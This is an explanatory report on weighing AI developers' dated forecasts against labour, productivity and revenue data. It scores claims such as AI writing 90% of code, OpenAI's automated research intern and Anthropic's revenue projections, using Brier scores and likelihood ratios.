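# Developers' timelines and economic data: how to weight them when forecasting the impact of AI

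## Two kinds of evidence and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy rest mainly on two kinds of evidence. Companies that build AI systems say what they expect those systems to do, and often by when. Government agencies, researchers and the companies also publish figures on revenue, employment and productivity, which show what has happened so far. The two kinds of evidence often support different forecasts, so a government or an investor planning for the next few years has to decide how far to trust each.

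This disagreement can occur within a single company. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (reported in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026).

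Amodei's statement is a lab timeline, meaning a dated public expectation from an AI developer about what its systems will do or cause. A lab timeline should be reported with the name and job title of the person who gave it, because a single lab may publish several views, as Anthropic has. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) raised the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. Three months later, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper McCrory co-wrote, set out a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030 and declined to put a probability on any of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and people checked, noted more generally that colleagues looking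 at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

The economic evidence isn't independent of the labs either. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of what people use Claude for, and the January 2026 edition drew on a sample from 2 million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Outside researchers rely on the index heavily. Edlich and Slok, at the investment firm Apollo, used it to study wages and employment across 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). McCrory's finding uses government unemployment figures, but Claude usage determines which workers count as heavily affected. If that usage misrepresents how the wider economy uses AI, the comparison will be skewed, whoever runs it.

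### From a model's ability to national statistics

A capability forecast is about what a system will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. An impact forecast is about an effect on jobs, output, prices or revenue outside the developer. Amodei made an impact forecast. The same Axios article quoted a capability forecast from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who expected an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025.

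Mixing the two up leads people to argue over forecasts that don't conflict. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and they may both be right.

The adoption lag separates the two kinds of evidence. It is the time between a system being able to do a task and its use showing in economic figures. During that time, the model's developer or another firm builds a product around it, and customers adopt the product. They then reorganise their work, which may mean moving data, changing who checks what, or hiring fewer people. Eventually the changes become large enough to show in national statistics. Anton Korinek, the working paper's lead author, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks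 to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that amazing AI that nobody uses will have no economic impact.

Tests of models give evidence about the start of this chain, as do many estimates of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is being used for. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers using a chatbot on the tasks in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. They estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. In Anthropic's usage data, however, they found little Claude use on 79% of the tasks where they predicted large savings.

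The gap between ability and adoption is wide, though probably not as wide as it looks. The simulated workers were language models, so nobody timed real workers, and Claude's logs don't include work that people do with other companies' models. Wan and colleagues also warn that exposure doesn't guarantee higher productivity or displacement (the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work).

Revenue and usage figures cover the middle of the chain. Revenue shows that somebody paid for a product, but its value as evidence of adoption depends on who paid and for what. Usage data show which tasks people use a model for, but not whether their firms changed as a result.

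The reorganisation of work is the hardest part to observe, because no regular national series measures it. McCrory said at Harvard in September 2026 that large companies keep their data behind internal barriers, and that a capable model may make little difference until they pay to rearrange the data and give the model context (Zhao Ying, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). Heavy AI use with flat productivity may mean that firms are partway through this spending, or that it will never pay off for them.

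Korinek and colleagues model much of this chain. Their main inputs are the fraction of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, the productivity gain per task, and how far AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. The outputs include growth, wages and unemployment. In the modest scenario reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI handles 4% of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger than without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, GDP is 32% larger and unemployment is close to 12%. AI's share of the work is about eight times larger in the extreme scenario, but its effect on GDP is 20 times larger because the scenarios differ in more than how much people use AI. Knowing one input exactly therefore still leaves most of the forecast uncertain.

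### The economic series and their delays

| Series | Who produces it | What it measures | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | AI developers | Adoption among one developer's customers | Weeks to months, at the developer's choice |
| Company revenue | The companies | Sales of products | About six weeks after the quarter for listed US firms; no fixed schedule for private ones |
| Adoption surveys | The US Census Bureau and private pollsters | Whether firms or workers report using AI | A few weeks |
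| Employment and unemployment | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs, and people looking for work | About three weeks, then revisions |
| Labour productivity | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Output per hour worked | About six weeks after the quarter, then revisions |

Employment figures get the most attention. Each month's payroll survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th, and the first estimate appears about three weeks after the reference period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Employment Situation Report*. The bureau revises the estimate in each of the next two months as late replies come in. Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026), in *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, put the response rate at just above 55% for the first estimate and about 91% for the second.

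The bureau makes a larger correction once a year. It compares its survey with a nearly complete count of jobs for March, taken mostly from unemployment insurance tax records, and publishes the result the following February. The most recent correction lowered the estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 0.54%, or more than 800,000 jobs. These corrections also change older figures, and in February 2024 the bureau was still revising its figure for April 2022, almost two years later.

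PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the two previous months. Revisions are often much larger than 6,000. In Pinheiro and Quinlan's data, which begin in 1980, a quarter of all monthly changes ended up more than 67,000 above the first estimate and another quarter more than 58,000 below it. The November figure therefore can't yet show whether the number of jobs rose or fell, let alone whether AI had anything to do with it.

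The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, which counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have recently looked for it (or expect to be recalled from a layoff). In the same release, the rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. A forecast of "job losses" would therefore have been scored as correct that month and a forecast of "higher unemployment" as wrong.

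Publication delays can hide a few months of change, and revisions can change the figures for another year or two. These delays are too short to explain a gap of many years between an ability and its measured effect, so the explanation must lie in an earlier step, before publication.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires fixed wording, a deadline and a published measure to judge it by. These should be set before anyone looks at the outcome, because afterwards a generous reader can interpret almost any prediction as correct.

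The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Reframing the question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same.

Amodei's forecast is hard to score because "could" is compatible with any outcome, "one to five years" leaves a four-year range, and the monthly jobs release doesn't report entry-level white-collar work separately. The unemployment part is easier to score if read as a claim that the official US rate will reach 10% by May 2030. On that reading, the one-year version has failed, since the rate was 4.2% in June 2026, and the five-year version is still open.

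McCrory's forecast is also hard to score. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher" in a year's time, "at least not because of AI". He gave no threshold for "noticeably", and testing the second condition requires an estimate of what unemployment would have been without AI, which no agency publishes. The two forecasts are also compatible, because unemployment could stay near 4% until July 2027, when McCrory's year ends, and pass 10% in 2029. The headline verdict that the chief executive "was wrong" came almost four years before the end of the chief executive's forecast period.

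Once the terms are fixed, the error for a dated event is the year it happened minus the year forecast. If planners expected a railway to open in 2010 and it opened in 2016, the error is +6 years, and the forecast was early because it named a date before the event. A negative error means the forecast was late, because the event came before the date named. If the railway still hadn't opened in 2026, the error would be at least +16 years, and the forecast should stay in the record with that lower bound. Dropping unfinished cases would make forecasters who tend to name dates too early look more accurate than they are.

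The natural way to measure the error in a forecast of a quantity is the ratio of forecast to outcome. If the forecast is 30 million passengers and the actual number is 10 million, the ratio is 3. A ratio of one third is an equally large error in the other direction.

The two measures are linked when a quantity grows at a steady yearly rate *g*:

error in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

If sales double every year, a forecast that is four times too high is only two years early. At 3% annual growth, the same forecast is about 47 years early. A forecast for a fast-growing industry can therefore have a large error as a ratio but a small one in years, so it helps to report both.

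Forecasts that state a probability need a different scoring rule, usually the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the true chance is *q* but announces *p* should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The rule therefore rewards honesty, since exaggerating for effect or hedging to look safe makes the expected score worse. A forecast that says only that something "could" happen can't be scored this way because it gives no probability.

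A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event sensibly given a 20% chance will still happen one time in five and make the forecast look bad. With many scored forecasts, one can calculate a base rate, which is how often forecasts of a given kind have come true.

### The likelihood ratio

Forecasters can't score a forecast until they know the outcome. Until then, they can use the likelihood ratio to judge how much each new figure should change their opinion. This ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

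Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that a buried water pipe is leaking. After a dry week, a leak would produce a damp patch on the lawn 60% of the time. Without a leak, a patch would appear 5% of the time. If the homeowner finds a patch, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 in favour of a leak. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 12 gives odds of 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%.

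Suppose the lawn is dry. It would be dry 40% of the time with a leak and 95% of the time without one, so the ratio is about 0.42 and the chance of a leak falls from 10% to about 4.5%. But if any leak began only an hour ago, water would hardly have had time to surface. Suppose a wet patch would have appeared by now 8% of the time with a leak and 5% of the time without one. The ratio for a dry lawn is then 92 ÷ 95, or 0.97, and the homeowner's estimate barely moves, from 10% to 9.7%. A dry lawn is informative only if water from a leak should have reached the surface by now.

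Much of the argument over AI and the economy concerns data that fit more than one scenario. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted labour-market data fit both a world in which the effects stay small and the very beginning of a more extreme path. In their model, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. If that timing is right, calm employment figures in 2026 are about equally likely under the modest and extreme scenarios (a likelihood ratio close to one), so they should change few minds about which lies ahead. The timing is an assumption, though, and it comes from a developer's own institute. The same figures would be strong evidence against a forecast of large job losses in 2026.

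## What developers said their models would do: AI-written code and automated research

Forecasts about software are the easiest lab timelines to score, because developers gave some of them deadlines of months and those deadlines have passed.

### The 90% forecast

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, though programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, interpreted the 90% as a share of all code produced. Fore also quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who expected 20–30%.

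Because Amodei said "may", the twelve-month part of his forecast is as hard to score as his "could" about jobs. The 90% part has a number and a deadline (September 2025 at the latest), but he didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as writing it.

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and he answered that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

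Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim against public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote roughly half of the lines Anthropic merged into code that other employees might use or customers might receive. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The whole company might also have been close to 90% if all useful code were counted, including scripts run once and thrown away. Anthropic had published no count, so these are an informed outsider's estimates.

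The claims rose again in early 2026. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that AI produced all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson gave a lower company-wide figure of 70–90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

Nobody has a count of all code. Nolan cited a study, published in *Science* in January 2026 and so using older data, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A more recent figure comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. By the end of its study period, 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) contained traceable AI use. The true share must be higher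 because, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains, tools that complete a line as the programmer types leave no trace, whereas coding agents leave configuration files and author credits.

Google has reported much higher shares for its own new code: 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google develops AI itself, so its figures are a poor guide to the share at banks or government departments. For public code outside the labs, the best available estimate for 2026 is at least 17%, and probably a good deal more, but the evidence is still far from showing that the share is 90%.

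| What "90% of the code" means | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All code | About 29% of US Python functions on GitHub; 75% of new code at Google in 2026 | Missed |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025; 70–90% in January 2026 | Missed, early by about four months or more |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly met |
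| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams by October 2025 | Met, or nearly |

Greenblatt read the forecast as a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Its Brier score depends on which code is counted. If only code merged at Anthropic counts, the share didn't reach 90% in time, and the score is 0.65² = 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. If all useful code counts and the share did reach 90% in time, the score is 0.35² = 0.12, which is better than 0.25.

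The accuracy of Krishna's forecast also depends on which measure is used. The GitHub estimate of 29% falls within his range of 20–30% and is about a third of Amodei's 90%, while Google's 75% is close to Amodei's figure and about three times Krishna's. Krishna also gave no date, so he could claim to have been right in 2025 whatever happened afterwards.

Amodei's forecast may turn out to be only a little early, even for companies other than Anthropic. At Google, the share of new code written by AI rose from 25% to 50% to 75%. Each step tripled the odds that AI had written a given piece of code, and one more tripling would bring the share to 90%. The first step took about a year. If that pace continued, the forecast would be one or two years early for Google. A planner who rejected it in 2025 because the share was then 25% would have made a larger mistake than Amodei.

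### From code to finished software

The share of code that AI writes is a bad measure of how much work it has replaced. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a week by hand and then starts using an AI that adds another 900. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer is typing as much as before, and the 900 lines may be worth very little. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Two large studies from 2026 make it possible to check guesses like this.

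In the broader of the two studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. They didn't compare adopters with colleagues who apparently hadn't adopted the tools, because some of those colleagues were probably using AI privately.

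They estimated separate effects for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit files while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone. Added together, the effects shrink at each step towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Change after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
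| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If AI wrote all the extra lines and people wrote as many as before, AI's share of the code would be about 94%. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true for these developers in a world with only 30% more software releases. (This is a rough calculation, since the study averages each developer's percentage change and less active developers had the largest ones.)

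Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If AI supplied unlimited code and human effort stayed fixed, the next stage's output would grow by a factor of

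(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage by which that output initially rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. With *θ* at one half, the limit is a 26% increase, however good the AI is at writing code. The limit disappears if AI can also do the reviewing, so the model doesn't put a permanent cap on AI's effect.

The 30% figure for releases is less reliable than the 180% rise in commits. It adds a 10% effect among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to a 20% effect from supervised agents in 2025, and leaves out any releases that agents working alone made possible. Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for internal use. Its adopters started before 2026, and later adopters may have gained more, since the effect on Claude Code users' commits rose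 sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps were being released since mid-2025, but the total use of apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or customers haven't found them yet, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

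The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a single company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

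The company hit the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so something like Amodei's 90% prediction came true there, about seven months after the latest date he gave.

It is harder to say how much of the doubling was due to AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as an effect of the time period instead of AI, which He and colleagues think understates an effect that grows with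 use. Their argument is reasonable, but the range of estimates is still wide, even though the company's data are unusually good.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have inflated their numbers to meet the public target by splitting work into smaller pull requests. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, which was much smaller in older repositories (12%) than in newer ones (44%). Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but the share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

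The studies mostly measure different stages, so a doubling in one and a 30% gain in the other don't necessarily conflict. Both count pull requests, and there the raw increases are similar, at 2.5 times on GitHub and 2.1 times at the company. He and colleagues didn't measure what the added code accomplished, and they describe their company as so favourable to AI that its results are closer to an upper bound than an average. A forecaster who knew in March 2025 that the 90% forecast would come true at that company would still have needed separate evidence to predict output, and further evidence to predict sales or jobs.

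### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

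On that wording, the forecast was exactly on time. Will Douglas Heaven's earlier *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which drew on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a more capable intern that would handle tasks of a few days independently. The word "independently" may have been the reporter's, and human interns work under direction too, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its goal. But it does affect how the forecast is scored. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That record is good enough for an intern that works "under human direction", but probably not for one that works independently for days.

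The most widely repeated number in the announcement was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. A researcher who ran four agents for just over six hours would reach 3.1, whether or not the agents produced anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but the figure measures only how long the agents ran.

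OpenAI was more careful, warning that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't match these figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company noted that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI said its findings fit a general impression among staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but it didn't estimate by how much.

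Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. An AI agent judged whether another agent had succeeded at a task, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

A lab's announcement that it has met its goal is weaker evidence when the lab grades itself. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has met a demanding version of its goal. If it has, suppose there is a 95% chance that it will announce success. If it has met only a weaker version, there might still be a 40% chance, because the lab can choose the wording. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4, so an announcement raises the outsider's estimate to about 70%. Now suppose an independent assessor with a fixed test would be just as likely to announce a real success, but would wrongly announce one only 10% of the time.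 The ratio would then be 9.5, and the same announcement would raise the estimate to about 90%. These probabilities are invented, but with other numbers too, an announcement should raise the estimate less if the lab is more likely to make it without having met the demanding version.

OpenAI's announcement still has some value as evidence. Greenblatt, who sharply criticized Amodei's remarks about code, also wrote that he believes specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. OpenAI's announcement falls between an interview and a system card. It gives methods and unflattering details, and the details are better evidence than the headline.

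### Google DeepMind's account of its own speed

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability, a more direct measure of progress, had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

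In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons its models were getting better. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explained the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors.

With a definition that broad, both statements can be true. AI might be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old rate, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The lab may also have sped up between the two statements, though a few weeks is a short time for a measurable change. But anyone who read only the November remark would probably conclude that AI was accelerating AI research at Google, and the October measurements don't support that.

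The October report should count for more, since it compared a series of measurements with a trend. But it is self-graded too, and a lab's incentives are mixed because investors may like to hear about self-improving AI, while regulators may not. Google DeepMind's finding also weakens the case for reading OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays as a threefold speed-up. Both labs hand much of their coding to AI, but only Google DeepMind reported on its overall rate of progress, and it found little change.

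### Dates that have passed and dates still open

Forecasts of more general abilities have longer deadlines and usually looser definitions. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said in an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years. That deadline passed in April 2026, and on any ordinary reading the forecast had not come true. Systems had by then overtaken experts at many tasks, but Musk's wording implies a system more capable than people overall. In September 2026 OpenAI still relied on people to choose its research questions, and according to Heaven's report, Pachocki doesn't expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" even by 2028.

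| Forecast | Stated | Latest date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the smartest human (Musk) | April 2024 | April 2026 | Missed |
| AI doing most or all software engineering from start to finish (Amodei) | January 2026 | January 2027 | Open |
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |
| An automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |

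Amodei made the software engineering forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from this. It covers much more than the 90% forecast did, because most of a software engineer's job is not typing code. As with his twelve-month forecast of 2025, he said only that it might happen.

In a submission to the US government, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. It described a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That standard is demanding, but Anthropic named no test for it, so people could disagree about whether a model that proves famous theorems but struggles with an ordinary office project meets it. Greenblatt worried in 2025 that if the date turned out to be wrong, Anthropic would admit it late or not at all.

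OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. That description doesn't specify how much less, and the company hasn't said who will judge the result. Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company is around the start of 2032, although he thinks it could plausibly happen before 2029. The two dates are almost four years apart, but one is for less supervision and the other for full automation, so OpenAI could announce success in March 2028 and Greenblatt could still be right.

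## AI revenue: what was expected and what was earned

A lab has less freedom to define revenue than to define an "automated research intern", especially once it has to file accounts with a regulator. Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, a few weeks before its shares began trading on Nasdaq, so outsiders can now compare its earlier forecasts with what it earned. OpenAI's figures still come mostly from unnamed people who know what it told investors.

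Anthropic's revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low, which suggests that labs don't always exaggerate. Independent forecasters also guessed too low. Some of the largest disagreements about "AI revenue" are about what the term means.

### Kinds of AI revenue

Infrastructure revenue comes from selling chips or renting out computers. Model revenue comes from selling access to a model, usually to software companies that pay by use. Application-layer revenue is what customers pay for finished AI products, such as a chatbot subscription or a tool that reviews contracts. One company can earn more than one kind. For example, Anthropic sells model access to makers of coding tools and also sells Claude Code, which competes with those tools.

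Adding these kinds of revenue together counts some money more than once. For example, a customer might pay an application company $100, of which $60 goes to a lab for model access, and $40 of that $60 goes to a cloud company for computing.

| Company | Reported revenue | Paid to the next company | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Lab | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $0 | $40 |
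| Total | $200 | $100 | $100 |

The three companies correctly report revenue totaling $200, but the customer spent only $100. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), an independent count covering 68 companies, gives a real example. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, received 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the capacity to its own customers.

Companies also differ in how they record sales through a partner. If a customer buys $100 of a lab's AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, the lab can record the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense (gross), or record only its own $80 as revenue (net). Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic uses the gross method and OpenAI uses the net method for certain partner sales, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Both comply with accounting rules, because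 the right method depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The choice greatly affects Anthropic's reported revenue, because it made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (FutureSearch, 2026).

Labs most often quote their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Its run rate reached $30 billion by April 2026, according to IDC's *Circular Financing Has Muddied the AI Story* (2026), but its revenue over the twelve months to March was about $9 billion, because sales were growing so fast. A run rate is better understood as a forecast that sales will stay at their current level. This one was much too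 low, since Anthropic earned $28.5 billion in the next six months.

### Anthropic's forecasts and results

Around the start of 2025, Anthropic projected revenue for the year of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, The Information reported. The company earned $4.6 billion. The Information later reported that in early 2026 Anthropic raised its forecast for that year by 20%, to as much as $18 billion, and projected $55 billion for 2027. The 20% increase implies an earlier 2026 forecast of about $15 billion.

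Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) took the second and third figures from the company's amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, and the running total for the year must have passed $18 billion in July.

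| Period | Forecast | Date of forecast | Revenue | Forecast ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, base case | $2bn | About the start of 2025 | $4.6bn | 0.43 |
| 2025, optimistic case | $4bn | About the start of 2025 | $4.6bn | 0.87 |
| 2026 | About $15bn | Summer 2025 | $33.2bn in nine months | Below 0.45 |
| 2026 | Up to $18bn | Early 2026 | $33.2bn in nine months | Below 0.54 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn | By June 2026 | $11.6bn | 0.94 |
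| 2027 | $55bn | Early 2026 | Open | Open |

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported a second-quarter revenue forecast that was only 6% too low, but the quarter was nearly over by then. The forecasts for whole years were much less accurate.

If fourth-quarter revenue only equals the third quarter's, Anthropic will earn about $50 billion in 2026, nearly its forecast for 2027. Its $18 billion forecast for 2026 would then be too low by a factor of 2.8. But because revenue would have grown elevenfold in a year, the formula for converting ratios into years gives an error of only −0.43 years, meaning that revenue would have reached the forecast level about five months earlier than Anthropic expected.

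These forecasts were probably more cautious than Amodei's forecasts about jobs. Anthropic gave its revenue forecasts to investors, who would have complained about a shortfall and welcomed a surplus, and it knew that its accounts would eventually show whether it had been right. Amodei risks much less when he tells an interviewer what unemployment will be in 2030. Revenue above forecast is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's impact forecasts are also too low.

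### OpenAI's forecasts and the missing $20 billion

OpenAI's goal for 2025 was $13 billion in revenue, according to The Information, which was probably close to what it earned. Its run rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and had only just passed $10 billion by mid-2025. IDC, a market research company, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, but OpenAI can hardly have earned that much at those run rates, so the figure is probably its run rate at the end of the year. Steady growth between those three run rates would produce revenue of very roughly $11 billion for the year.

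The figures for 2026 are more confusing. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the *Financial Times* reported that it was approaching $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a source who said the higher figure, which some outlets gave as $68 billion, included partners' gross revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's. On the day of the *Financial Times* report, the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% and CoreWeave's shares fell 8%. If the source was right, investors were reacting mainly to a change of accounting method, since OpenAI's customers hadn't spent any less.

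Another account makes the higher figure look more like a mistake. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Information traced the figure to one investor's estimate. The estimate followed a statement by OpenAI's chief financial officer that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reports in August had put the run rate above $40 billion, and $40 billion increased by 70% is $68 billion. The investor may have applied three months of growth to a figure from the middle of those months. The August figure also included sales through Microsoft that had stopped bringing OpenAI any money around April.

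The two labs' revenues can be compared only if they are counted the same way. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, counted gross, was equivalent to $68 billion a year. FutureSearch estimated that switching to net would have cut Anthropic's headline figure by 20–40%. Even 20% seems high, since it would mean that the cloud companies kept about 42% of what they sold. A 20% cut would leave Anthropic at $54 billion, not far above OpenAI's $50 billion. Anthropic was therefore probably ahead, but by less than the headlines suggested.

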